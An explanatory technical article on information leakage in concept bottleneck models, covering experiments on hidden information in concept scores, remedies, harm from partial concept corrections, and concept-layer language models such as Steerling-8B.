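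The scores were informative because a graded score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no. Of two images that are clearly not fours, one can still resemble a four more than the other. The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Training did not reward the network for passing on this information, which was a by-product of giving graded answers.

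In a second experiment, each data point had two features, and the points were divided among three concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A label predictor given the network's raw concept scores reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% possible directly from the features. Squashing the scores to between 0 and 1 reduced accuracy to 89.5%.

This may help explain a result from Koh and colleagues. Their joint bird model passed on raw scores, and its species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4% when they used probabilities instead. They suspected that converting the scores to probabilities made training harder, but it may also have removed some of the leaked information.

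### Missing concepts and simple label predictors

A jointly trained model can gain more label accuracy by leaking when its concept set is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent quantities, each positive half the time, and set the label to yes if at least two were positive. They trained a model with named concepts for only two of the three quantities.

With the two true concepts, no model can exceed 75% accuracy. The two concepts agree half the time, which settles the label. When they disagree, the third quantity decides the label, so a model without it can only guess. Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit at about 83%, but a network that received the two true concepts reached exactly 75%. The jointly trained model was right more than 90% of the time. Either of its named values could be used to partly predict the sign of the third quantity, with an AUC of about 0.75.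 AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Adding an extra, unnamed value did not solve the problem, because it did not reliably capture the missing quantity and in some runs carried information about the named ones. Even when all three quantities had names, each value predicted the other two with an AUC above 0.6.

A complete concept set can also leak if the label predictor is too simple for the task. Suppose that A and B are independent yes/no concepts and the label is yes when exactly one of them is true. The label predictor can only compare a weighted sum of the two values with a threshold. With the true values, no such rule gets more than three of the four cases right. A jointly trained network can help by reporting these values:

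| True A | True B | Label | Reported A | Reported B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0 | No | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A threshold of 1.3 on the sum now gets every case right, and the reported values still round to the correct concepts. The network has solved the part of the task that the label predictor could not, and encoded the answer in the decimals. A more flexible label predictor could combine the true values correctly without this extra information. But it can also decode subtler signals, so making the predictor more flexible helps only if the concepts are complete.

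### Random concepts as a nonsense control

If almost any set of graded scores can pass on information about the image, high accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts were well chosen. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts. They labelled a concept true if a randomly weighted sum of the image's pixel values was below a random threshold. They used only images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to tell odd from even.

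Adding more random concepts raised accuracy, which approached the 99% that a network reached directly from the 784 pixels. Graded scores always gave higher accuracy than yes/no values for the same concepts.

Meaningless scores can still preserve an image. Suppose each score is a weighted sum of pixels, so that s = W × x, where s lists the scores, x lists the pixels and W holds random weights. If there are as many scores as pixels, W almost certainly has an inverse, and x = W⁻¹ × s recovers the whole image. With fewer scores, only part of the image can be recovered, but that may be enough to classify the image. This is only an approximation, because real concept scores are not simple weighted sums.

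Restricting concepts to yes/no values limits the information they can carry but doesn't make them meaningful. Ten yes/no answers can form 1,024 patterns, far more than needed to tell four digits apart. With random concepts, the yes/no values also predicted the label better as more concepts were added, although less well than the graded scores did.

Researchers therefore need to compare a concept model's accuracy with that of the same model using the same number of random concepts. Only the difference can be credited to the experts' choice of concepts. Random concepts may do less well on photographs than on these digits, which vary in relatively few ways, so researchers have to run this comparison for each task.

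### Why yes/no concepts lose accuracy

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, started from models that pass only yes/no concept values to a label predictor trained on the true concept values. Such a predictor can't learn to use extra information encoded in graded values, but these models are less accurate than models that pass graded values. Havasi and colleagues identified two causes of this lower accuracy.

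The first is an incomplete concept set. They measure this with a completeness score:

completeness = I(label; concepts) / I(label; concepts and image)

The completeness score is 1 if the concepts contain all the information in the image about the label, and 0 if they contain none of it. In the task with three quantities, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the image provides nearly all of that bit. The two named concepts provide 0.5 bits, so the score is about 0.5. In the coin example, the score is 0.

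The second is that most models predict each concept separately, although some combinations are impossible. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the image leaves the two equally likely. A model that samples each answer separately, with a probability of 0.5, will predict both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time, so half of its answers describe no real animal. A label predictor that receives the graded pair (0.5, 0.5) can learn that it means "one or the other", so graded values also have a legitimate use.

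To avoid impossible combinations of concepts, Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. Once the model has predicted fur, it can rule out scales. To make up for incomplete concept sets, they add a residual channel of unnamed yes/no values. A user can include this channel for accuracy or average over its likely values to get a prediction based only on the named concepts.

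With both changes, the yes/no models became competitive with leaking models, and their concepts were much more accurate. But as Koh and colleagues had already pointed out, the residual channel may also carry information about a named concept, so changing the named value may not change everything the model uses about that concept.

### Two scores for leakage

These experiments detected leakage by building special tasks or removing concepts. The two scores of Parisini and colleagues, whose article appeared in its final form in 2026, measure it in a trained model. Simplified to a single concept A, with learned value â, label Y and another concept B, they are

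concepts-task leakage = [I(â; Y) − I(A; Y)] / H(Y)

interconcept leakage = [I(â; B) − I(A; B)] / H(B)

In this example, the label is yes if at least two of A, B and D are true. The three are independent, and each is true half the time. D has no named concept. The label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and so does B. Knowing the true value of A provides 0.19 bits about the label, because the chance of yes rises from 50% to 75% if A is true and falls to 25% if it is false. Knowing A together with either B or D provides 0.5 bits about the label.

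| What the learned value of A reveals | Bits about the label | Concepts-task leakage | Bits about B | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| A and D | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same concepts-task score but different problems. If the value of A also reveals B, the model as a whole gains no information, since B has its own place in the layer. But a person reading the values can no longer tell which concept the label depends on. If the value of A reveals D, the model uses information that isn't in its list of concepts. The interconcept score distinguishes the two cases.

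Makonnen and colleagues' measure, applied to all the named concepts together, also distinguishes the second row from the third. Once the true A and B are known, the second row's values add no information about the label, while the third row's add 0.5 bits.

Parisini and colleagues found that their two scores strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts, and predict it better than earlier measures. The scores are therefore useful for spotting problems before anyone relies on corrections. However, calculating them requires the true concept values, and they use mutual information, which is hard to estimate when a concept is represented by many numbers.

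### Concept embeddings and a misleadingly low score

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, represent each concept as a vector, or list of numbers, to make up for incomplete concept sets. The network computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent" from the image, then mixes them according to the concept's probability. A person who marks the concept as present selects the "present" vector, but the network still computes that vector from the image.

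Concept embedding models therefore leak information about the label by design. Parisini and colleagues found that these models' vectors also unintentionally carry information about other concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that concept embedding models may be less interpretable than ordinary concept bottleneck models, because a vector has more room for unrelated information. The good accuracy of concept embedding models is thus not evidence that the named concepts explain the predictions.

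A low leakage score can also be misleading, because leakage scores don't measure how the concept values affect the prediction. An ordinary image classifier that separately displays accurate concepts would score close to zero, since its concept values can stay free of extra information when the prediction doesn't need them. One way to test whether a model uses its concepts is to swap their values between images and see whether the predictions change. If they don't, the low score is not evidence of how the model reached its answer.

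### Penalising what a concept doesn't need

*There Was Never a Bottleneck* traces leakage to the training goal. Ordinary training requires each value to contain enough information to predict its concept, but allows it to contain other information too. A value could even encode the entire image and still meet the requirement. The paper's alternative, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for any information in a value that the true concept doesn't explain.

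For a yes/no concept, the target value is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the network's value and this target. If the network gives one black-winged bird 2.6 and another 3.4, the penalty applies to both values, although both clearly mean "black wings".

The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. Without it, the label predictor could distinguish 3.000 from 3.001, so a code could use tiny gaps that carry a negligible penalty. The noise makes such close values almost impossible to tell apart, so a useful code needs larger gaps, which increase the penalty.

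The average penalty, before it is multiplied by its weight γ, is at least I(value; image | concept), the information that the value carries about the image beyond the concept. Each leaked bit therefore adds at least γ bits to the loss. If the label predictor already makes full use of the concepts, that bit can lower the label error by at most one bit. So in principle, leaking no longer lowers the total loss once γ reaches 1. Stronger concept supervision has no such threshold, as the coin example showed.

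The penalty cannot supply information that the named concepts leave out. In the task with three quantities and two named concepts, accuracy would fall back to at most 75% once the leak was removed, unless the designer named the third quantity or allowed a residual channel.

### What the remedies cost

Several simple changes reduce leakage or the opportunity for it. The table shows how they affected errors on the bird and knee tasks. The 2023 figures come from *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, which trained bird models with a different image network.

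| Change | Task | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint to independent training | Birds, 2020 | 19.9% | 24.0% |
| Joint to independent training | Birds, 2023 | 21.3% | 22.5% |
| Raw scores to probabilities, joint training | Birds, 2020 | 19.9% | 22.4% |
| Raw scores to probabilities, joint training | Birds, 2023 | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Ten concepts to one, sequential training | Knees, 2021 | 0.42 | 0.56–0.76 |

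Independent training lowered accuracy by about four percentage points in 2020 and about one in 2023, so the loss depends heavily on the set-up. Not all of the loss comes from removing leaked information. An independently trained label predictor is trained only on exact yes/no concept values but receives graded ones in use, and this mismatch can also cause errors.

Passing only yes/no values avoids that mismatch. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes two ways to do this. One rounds each probability at 0.5, which prevents this kind of leakage but lowers accuracy. The other samples many sets of yes/no values from the probabilities and averages the resulting predictions, which preserves some of the model's uncertainty.

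Uncertainty matters most when a label depends on many concepts. *Measuring What Matters* has a model check images of completed Sudoku boards against 27 rules, one for each row, column and block. If the model has an independent 1% chance of error on each rule and reports only yes/no answers, it will reject about 24% of valid boards (1 − 0.99²⁷). Graded values could show which answers were doubtful.

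*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* uses Monte Carlo dropout, the method that produced ranges of predictions in the lake models, to obtain graded values. It reports that these values contain no leaked information.

Limiting the number of concepts that a prediction can use also leaves less room for hidden information, since random concepts transmitted more of the image as their number grew. It makes explanations shorter too. But the limit does not prevent leakage on its own. In the knee experiment, sequential training with a single concept lost much of its accuracy, while joint training lost little because that one value also encoded information that the other nine would have supplied.

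Most such comparisons use the same few datasets. *Measuring What Matters* counted 123 papers on concept models since 2020, of which 72 used the bird photographs. It lists noisy, missing and subjective attribute labels among that dataset's faults. If a label is wrong, a correct value from the model may look like leakage, and a model trained on vague labels may need graded values to do well. The paper therefore generates images of robots with nine yes/no body-part features and a known rule that assigns each robot to one of two types. Researchers can then leave out a concept or corrupt its labels to find out whether a loss of accuracy comes from the model or the data.

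## Whether correcting a concept improves the prediction

Concept models often lose accuracy when leakage is removed, and a residual channel can restore it. In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether people can still reliably correct a model that has a residual channel. With suitable training, correcting every concept can improve predictions even when a model has hundreds of unnamed values, but correcting only some concepts can still make predictions slightly worse.

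### Correcting every concept or only a few

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call this failure intervention harm. For any set S of concepts,

harm(S) = average loss after correcting the concepts in S − average loss before any correction

The person always enters the true values, and the residual channel keeps its old ones. A positive result means entering the true values made the predictions worse. The harm is called full if S contains every concept and partial if S leaves some out.

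Full correction can help even when partial correction does harm. Suppose a label predictor identifies a species by whether its wings and tail are the same colour. In one photograph both are black, but the model predicts that neither is. The two errors cancel, so the predicted species is right. If a person corrects only the wings, the label predictor treats the colours as different and gets the species wrong. Correcting the tail as well makes the prediction right again. The concept values in this example carry no hidden information, so leakage is not the only reason partial correction can do harm.

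In practice, people correct only some of a model's concept errors. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 705 people either to spot fraudulent emails or to tell two species of sparrow apart. Some worked with a model that displayed six concepts and let them change the values. About a third of this group never changed any. Overall, the group changed 22% of the wrong values for emails and 33% for birds, but also 9% and 5% of the right ones. For birds, people gave the right answer 88% of the time when they had changed a concept and 79% when they had not. For emails, whose concepts were more subjective, the difference was not significant.

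People also change concepts for reasons other than correcting errors. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts split their changes almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features.

### The argument for keeping some leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that leakage makes corrections invalid. If a concept's value also carries other information, no single number means only "black wings", so a person has no correct value to enter. In models that use raw scores, complete certainty would also require an infinite score, so researchers usually enter the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". In the paper's experiments, the error of ordinary concept models could rise as more concepts were corrected. The paper argues that losing accuracy along with leakage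 is not a defect, since that accuracy came from information the concepts do not name. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also limits leakage during training, and reports that accuracy then rises steadily with each group of concepts corrected.

Espinosa Zarlenga, in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that removing all leakage would make these models impractical. Labelling concepts is expensive, and designers cannot foresee every concept that a future task will need. Methods exist for finding concepts automatically, but models built with them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. A useful model therefore needs some other way to carry the information that its concepts miss.

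Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a model with one shared residual channel R, they are

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, other reported concepts) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | other true concepts)

Here Y is the label, X the image, C the true concepts and Ĉᵢ the model's value for concept i. Sufficiency means the residual channel holds all the information about the label that the image contains beyond the named concepts. Localisation means each concept's own contribution stays in Ĉᵢ, the value a person would overwrite.

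The earlier coin model failed the sufficiency condition because it had no residual channel. With a residual channel that stored the second coin, the model would satisfy both conditions.

### Training on corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the usual loss:

loss = task error + λ_c × concept error + λ_int × task error with every concept corrected

For each training image, the label predictor makes one prediction from the model's own concept values and another from the true ones. Both predictions also use the residual channel. If λ_int is very large, the label predictor learns almost entirely from true concept values, as in independent training.

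The new term leads to sufficiency because the lowest value it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The uncertainty that remains about the label once the true concepts are known, H(Y | C), depends only on the data. Training can therefore lower the minimum only by making R carry more of the label information that the concepts lack. The proof assumes that corrections don't change R and that the label predictor is flexible enough to use it.

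The loss doesn't require localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a true concept value that is already available is simpler than encoding the same information elsewhere. An experiment with a bird classifier supports this. The classifier was ordinary except that the correction term wrote true concept values into 22 of its internal values during training. Although its loss had no concept-error term, those internal values came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

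### Twenty-two named concepts and 500 unnamed values

The main test used the 200 bird species but only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained model, which has little leakage, with a model that had 500 unnamed values in addition to the 22 concepts and was trained with the correction term.

| Model | Species right | Average concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 22 concepts | 47.6% | 93.9% |
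| 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values | 73.3% | 93.7% |

The unnamed values greatly improved accuracy and hardly affected the concept scores. The larger model also responded well to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the smaller model with all 22 concepts corrected. But without the correction term, correcting concepts barely changed the larger model's accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the two models used the concepts in similar ways. Both label predictors compute a weighted sum for each species, so the values with the five largest weights matter most individually. On average, the two models had 4.31 of these five values in common. Two copies of the smaller model, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45. Without the correction term, the larger model shared only 2.01 with the smaller one.

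This is good evidence that the correction term restores the role of the named concepts, but not that they account for most of the prediction. Many small weights can matter as much as a few large ones. Suppose five named values each have a weight of 1, 500 unnamed ones each have a weight of 0.1, and all of them vary independently by the same amount. The named values contribute 5 × 1² = 5 units of variance to the score, and the unnamed ones contribute 500 × 0.1² = 5. The top five weights would all belong to named concepts, but half of the score's variance would come from unnamed values that nobody can read.

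The two label predictors also learned partly from the same true concept values, so some similarity in their weights was to be expected.

### A true correction that makes the error larger

Verghese and colleagues proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions and still predict worse after a concept is corrected. They construct a case with one named concept, C, and one missing factor, U. Both are fair coin flips, and the target is Y = C + b × U. The example below uses b = 10.

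The model reports C wrongly with probability p. Its residual channel does not store U directly. It stores whether U differs from the reported value of C, so the label predictor needs that reported value to work out U. This table shows the cases in which the model reports C wrongly:

| True C | U | Target | Reported C | Residual | Prediction before | Prediction after correcting C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
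| 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 | differs | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | same | 0 | 11 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | same | 11 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | differs | 1 | 10 |

Before the correction, the model has C wrong and U right, so its prediction is off by 1. The correction fixes C, but the residual still describes U relative to the old value of C, so the label predictor gets U wrong and the prediction is off by 10. Every correction that changes C makes the error ten times larger. If p is 1%, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.

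The model nevertheless almost meets the sufficiency condition. Of the 1 bit that U contributes, the residual supplies about 0.92 bits once the true C is known. The model meets the localisation condition exactly, because the true concept and the reported one each contribute 1 bit about the target. But that condition compares amounts of information, not what the information is about, so it cannot detect that the reported value of C now also determines how to read the residual.

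The harm in the theorem is "arbitrarily large" only in absolute terms. To increase the harm while making concept errors rarer, the proof increases b, which also increases the scale of the target. Relative to the target's variance, the harm in this construction is always less than 4p. That is under 4% in the example, where 1% of predictions are wrong both before and after correction. The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions do not guarantee that a correction helps, but it does not show that a classifier with nearly perfect concepts could fail badly.

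Espinosa Zarlenga's paper had already acknowledged that the conditions are not enough, because the result also depends on how the label predictor uses the values. The construction also does not defeat the correction term, because training with that term would favour storing U directly in the residual, since correcting C would then remove the error completely.

### Harm partway through a sequence of corrections

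The correction term covers only the case in which a person corrects every concept. To test partial correction, Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, each with 32 unnamed values. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and measured the average loss on 2,374 test images after each step.

Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 without the correction term and lowered it by 0.0019 with the term. But 91.2% of the sequences still passed through at least one state that was worse than making no correction.

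Verghese and colleagues then added a term for partial correction. During training, they repeatedly pick a random set of concepts to correct, then correct one more. The penalty is

max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

If the extra correction raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.53, the penalty is 0.03, and if it lowers the loss, there is no penalty. The penalty can change the residual channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, so training can't reduce it by distorting the concepts.

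With both terms, the share of sequences that passed through a harmful state fell to 51.4%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77.9% with neither term, 78.2% with the full-correction term alone and 78.1% with both. The concept predictions became somewhat less accurate, as their mean squared error rose by about 10% with the full-correction term alone and 4% with both.

The harm was small on average. Verghese and colleagues counted a state as harmful if it raised the average loss by more than a hundred-millionth, and they counted a whole sequence as harmful if it contained one such state. The worst partial state they found for each concept set raised the loss by an average of 0.0054 with the full-correction term and 0.0004 with both terms. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right species, so an increase of 0.0054 is like that probability falling from 60% to 59.7%.

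These averages can hide larger effects on individual images. Using a different kind of concept model, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, raised the values of all the concepts labelled as present in each bird photograph. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The change corrected 60.7% of the wrong predictions but spoiled 9.9% of the right ones, or about 830 corrected and 440 spoiled in the test set of 5,794 photographs. A person checking a single case needs to know both numbers.

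Correcting concepts did more harm when the concepts explained less of the label. Verghese and colleagues found the same in simulated data, where they could test every order of correcting five concepts. Correction is therefore riskiest in the models that most need a residual channel.

### Corrections that give away the answer

Correcting all 50 concepts in Verghese and colleagues' models lowered the loss by only 0.0019, but other studies of birds report large gains. The results probably differ because Verghese and colleagues took the "true" values from labels for individual photographs, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga used the species-level labels of Koh and colleagues.

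With species-level labels, a correction can reveal a feature that is not visible in the photograph, which helps the model identify the species. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the true values of 22 such concepts, without any photographs, and it identified the species 84.9% of the time. A test that enters all 22 values therefore supplies much of the answer, a form of target leakage that makes correction look more useful than it would be to someone who has only the photograph.

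*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has the same problem more obviously. It tests correction by adding to a caption a concept chosen from the image's true class, which raises accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points.

Photograph-level labels are noisy, so some of the harm that Verghese and colleagues measured may come from entering false values as corrections. Bogani and colleagues avoided this by choosing bird photographs in which every concept was visible and checking the labels by hand.

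Shuffling the corrections can show whether their meaning matters. When Shi and colleagues shuffled the concept labels between concepts, keeping the same number for each image, accuracy on birds fell to 53.5%, whereas the unshuffled labels raised it to 83.2%. The benefit therefore depended on changing the right concepts. But for the training images, an automatic detector had looked only for concepts linked to the true class. If the test labels came from the same procedure, they also revealed part of the answer, and shuffling would have removed that help too.

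### Letting a correction change the unnamed values

In the theorem's construction, the harm arises because the residual stays the same when the concept changes. Switching both together would have given the right answer. Marcou and colleagues designed a model that tries to learn such links. For each image it estimates how the concepts and the unnamed values vary together. When a person corrects one concept, each unnamed value shifts on average by

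(its covariance with the concept ÷ the concept's variance) × the change in the concept

For example, if the covariance is 0.6 and the variance is 1, a correction that raises the concept's score by 2 raises the unnamed value by 1.2. If the covariance is zero, the unnamed value doesn't change.

With 22 bird concepts and 20 unnamed values, this model identified species with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without unnamed values. Correcting all the concepts raised its accuracy above 90%, though the corrections used species-level labels. The full-correction term was still necessary. Without it, correcting concepts in a model with 500 unnamed values barely changed accuracy, even though the unnamed values could respond. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the links within a single image may be too weak to matter much. They measured average accuracy after correcting random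 subsets of concepts but, unlike Verghese and colleagues, did not count harmful sequences of corrections.

### What a person still can't read

If correcting concepts improves the prediction, that shows the named concepts influence it, but not what the 500 unnamed values contain. A user could correct all 22 concepts, get a better answer and still not know why the model chose one species over another with the same 22 values.

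The model with unnamed values identified the species in 73.3% of photographs and the model without them in 47.6%. This suggests, though neither study measured it, that the first model gets about one photograph in four right because of information outside the named values. The true values of the 22 concepts are enough for 84.9% accuracy, so the second model's errors come mainly from predicting those values wrongly. The unnamed values may therefore partly provide a second, more accurate estimate of the same concepts, rather than only information about missing ones.

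Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage explains no more than one with it, and that partial explanations are still useful. The second point is fair, but the first confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining a model's prediction. Incomplete concepts cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species, but they can fully explain why a model predicted that species if the model uses only their yes/no values. An overseer who wants to know what the model is doing needs an explanation of the prediction, which the concepts cannot fully give when the model also uses the residual channel.

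Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that claims about lost interpretability can't be tested without an agreed definition. Researchers could still test a narrower claim by giving people only the named values, asking them to predict the model's answer, and comparing their success for models with and without a residual channel. Neither Espinosa Zarlenga nor Verghese and colleagues report such a test. Marcou and colleagues suggest that the learned links between concepts and unnamed values could help people work out what the unnamed values encode, but they leave this for later work.

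## Language models with a layer of named concepts

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the network computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final layer turns it into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model is more likely to write tokens with higher logits. Some designers add a concept layer between the hidden state and the final layer, and give some of its values names such as "sports" or "overpriced". The final layer computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of the concept layer's values, so anyone can calculate how much each named value contributed.

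Guide Labs, which develops such models, expects overseers to find the concepts that drove a harmful output, then suppress those concepts while the model runs (*Alignment Without Retraining*, 2026). Both steps depend on the values of the named concepts influencing what the model writes. But models that generate text also have an unnamed channel, which can influence the same words.

### Why no list of concepts is complete for text

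Choosing one of 200 bird species takes about 7.6 bits (log₂ 200), and a few dozen well-chosen attributes can supply most of that. A passage of text takes far more. In one experiment described below, a model wrote news with a perplexity of about 18, meaning that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict from the preceding text as a choice among 18 equally likely tokens. That is about 4.2 bits per token, or 420 bits for a passage of 100 tokens. The named concepts were four news topics, which can supply at most 2 of those bits.

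A longer list of concepts would help, but many word choices, such as which surname comes next or how to finish a clause, don't correspond to any general concept. Designers therefore add an unnamed channel, like the residual channel in image classifiers. This can be harmless if all information about the named concepts stays in the named values, but the channel carries so much of the text that this is hard to ensure.

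### Concept labels that depend on the answer

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, converted existing language models into concept models. Their version for classifying text needs no unnamed channel, because it only chooses among 2 to 14 classes. They built it as follows:

1. They asked ChatGPT for features typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. This gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset.
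2. A separate model scored how similar each concept was to each training text.
3. They set a score to zero if the concept came from the list for a class other than the text's true class.
4. They trained the concept layer to reproduce these scores, then trained a final layer to predict the class from the concept values.

The third step, which they call concept correction, brought accuracy close to that of an ordinary model (RoBERTa) trained for the same task:

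| Dataset | Ordinary model | Concept model without correction | Concept model with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News (4 topics) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia (14 kinds of entry) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

However, the correction changes what the concepts mean. If a customer calls a restaurant delicious but overpriced and rates it highly, the correction sets "overpriced" to zero, because that concept is on the negative list. The concept then means something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall". To predict it, the network has to judge the whole review first, as species-level labels encouraged bird models to identify the species before its attributes. The test scores are legitimate, since the model doesn't receive the class of a test text, but the higher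 accuracy is not evidence of better concepts.

Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate how well each concept's name matched the texts that activated it most. The average score was 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for a rival design. In a second task, people preferred the new model's explanations in half of their answers. The rival was trained on only 1,000 labelled texts per dataset, so the comparison partly reflects the amount of training data. A concept's value could also carry extra information even when its name matches the texts that activate it most.

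Removing a concept shows its effect more directly. Without "overpriced", the model changed its prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 Yelp reviews. A separate language model judged that 79% of these clearly said something was overpriced. For the other 21%, that model may have been wrong, or the concept's value may have responded to something else. Sun and colleagues didn't compare their concepts with random ones, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on the concepts' meaning.

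### Training the unnamed channel to forget

For text generation, Sun and colleagues added a concept layer and an unnamed channel to Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and used each dataset's classes as the named concepts. To keep the final layer from relying on the unnamed channel and ignoring the concepts, they used adversarial training. A small linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unnamed values, while the unnamed channel learns to produce values that prevent the classifier from doing so.

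To test steering, they set one concept to 100 and the others to zero, generated 100-token passages without a prompt, and used another model to check the topic or sentiment. The table also gives the text's perplexity, calculated with a separate copy of Llama 3 8B. Lower perplexity usually indicates more fluent text.

| Dataset | Success if all classes were equally likely | Steering success without adversarial training | Steering success with it | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, concept model |
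|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 50% | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp | 50% | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| AG News | 25% | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia | 7% | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 37.6 |

Adversarial training greatly improved steering, but it changed the accuracy of the named concepts by less than half a percentage point on every dataset. A model can therefore detect a topic almost perfectly in its concept layer and still generate most of its words from information that bypasses that layer.

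Fluency is harder to judge. Across three underlying models and four datasets, the concept model had higher perplexity than the ordinary one in 10 of 12 comparisons. Sun and colleagues still consider the perplexities similar, because badly broken text can reach about 500.

A chatbot from the same paper has separate values for recognising a harmful question and for making the reply harmful or harmless. It recognised harmful questions with 99.96% accuracy, and its replies matched the chosen setting 91% of the time. Recognising a harmful question doesn't by itself make the reply safe, because the reply is controlled separately.

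The linear classifier can miss information that the model uses. Suppose the unnamed channel contains two values, a and b, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The final layer computes logits of a + b for "goal", −a − b for "match", a − b for "profit" and b − a for "shares".

| a | b | Topic | Most likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Sport | goal |
| −1 | −1 | Sport | match |
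| 1 | −1 | Business | profit |
| −1 | 1 | Business | shares |

Whether the model writes about sport or business depends only on whether the unnamed values a and b are equal. Yet a linear classifier trained to predict topic probabilities from these values can do no better than assign each topic a probability of 50% in every row, which is the result that adversarial training aims for.

A newly trained, more flexible classifier could test for such codes, but Sun and colleagues report neither that test nor the final accuracy of their linear classifier. They also don't report how well the model writes with the unnamed channel removed, or whether random concepts would do as well. The steering results are good indirect evidence that less topic information remains in the channel. But a setting as high as 100 may override what remains, so these results are weaker evidence of the concepts' influence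 at ordinary values.

### How Steerling-8B divides a prediction

*Concept Layers* (2025) criticises these models because they depend on an outside language model for their concepts and are limited to one task. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, still takes its concepts from other language models, but it works on general text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built it.

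One language model tagged 44 million short passages. The researchers grouped similar tags and had the model name the groups, which produced 33,732 concepts in fields from mathematics to law. They then trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages, nearly all of Steerling's training text. Steerling splits each hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

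The known part is a sum of learned vectors, one for each labelled concept, weighted by how strongly the model detects the concept. The discovered part works the same way with about 101,000 concepts that have no names in advance, though people can sometimes name them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts per token. The remainder is whatever the other two parts leave out.

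To support this division, training rewarded the known part for matching the passage labels and the discovered part for reproducing what the known part missed, and penalised linear correlation between the two. To discourage leakage, training at first replaced the model's known part with one calculated from the passage labels, and later did so half the time. In a smaller model with about a billion parameters, fully phasing out this replacement did not change benchmark scores. But the match between the concepts' names and the words they promoted scored only about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the replacement was not fully phased out. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Madsen and colleagues phased it out only in a final stage of training, and the match stayed at 3.77.

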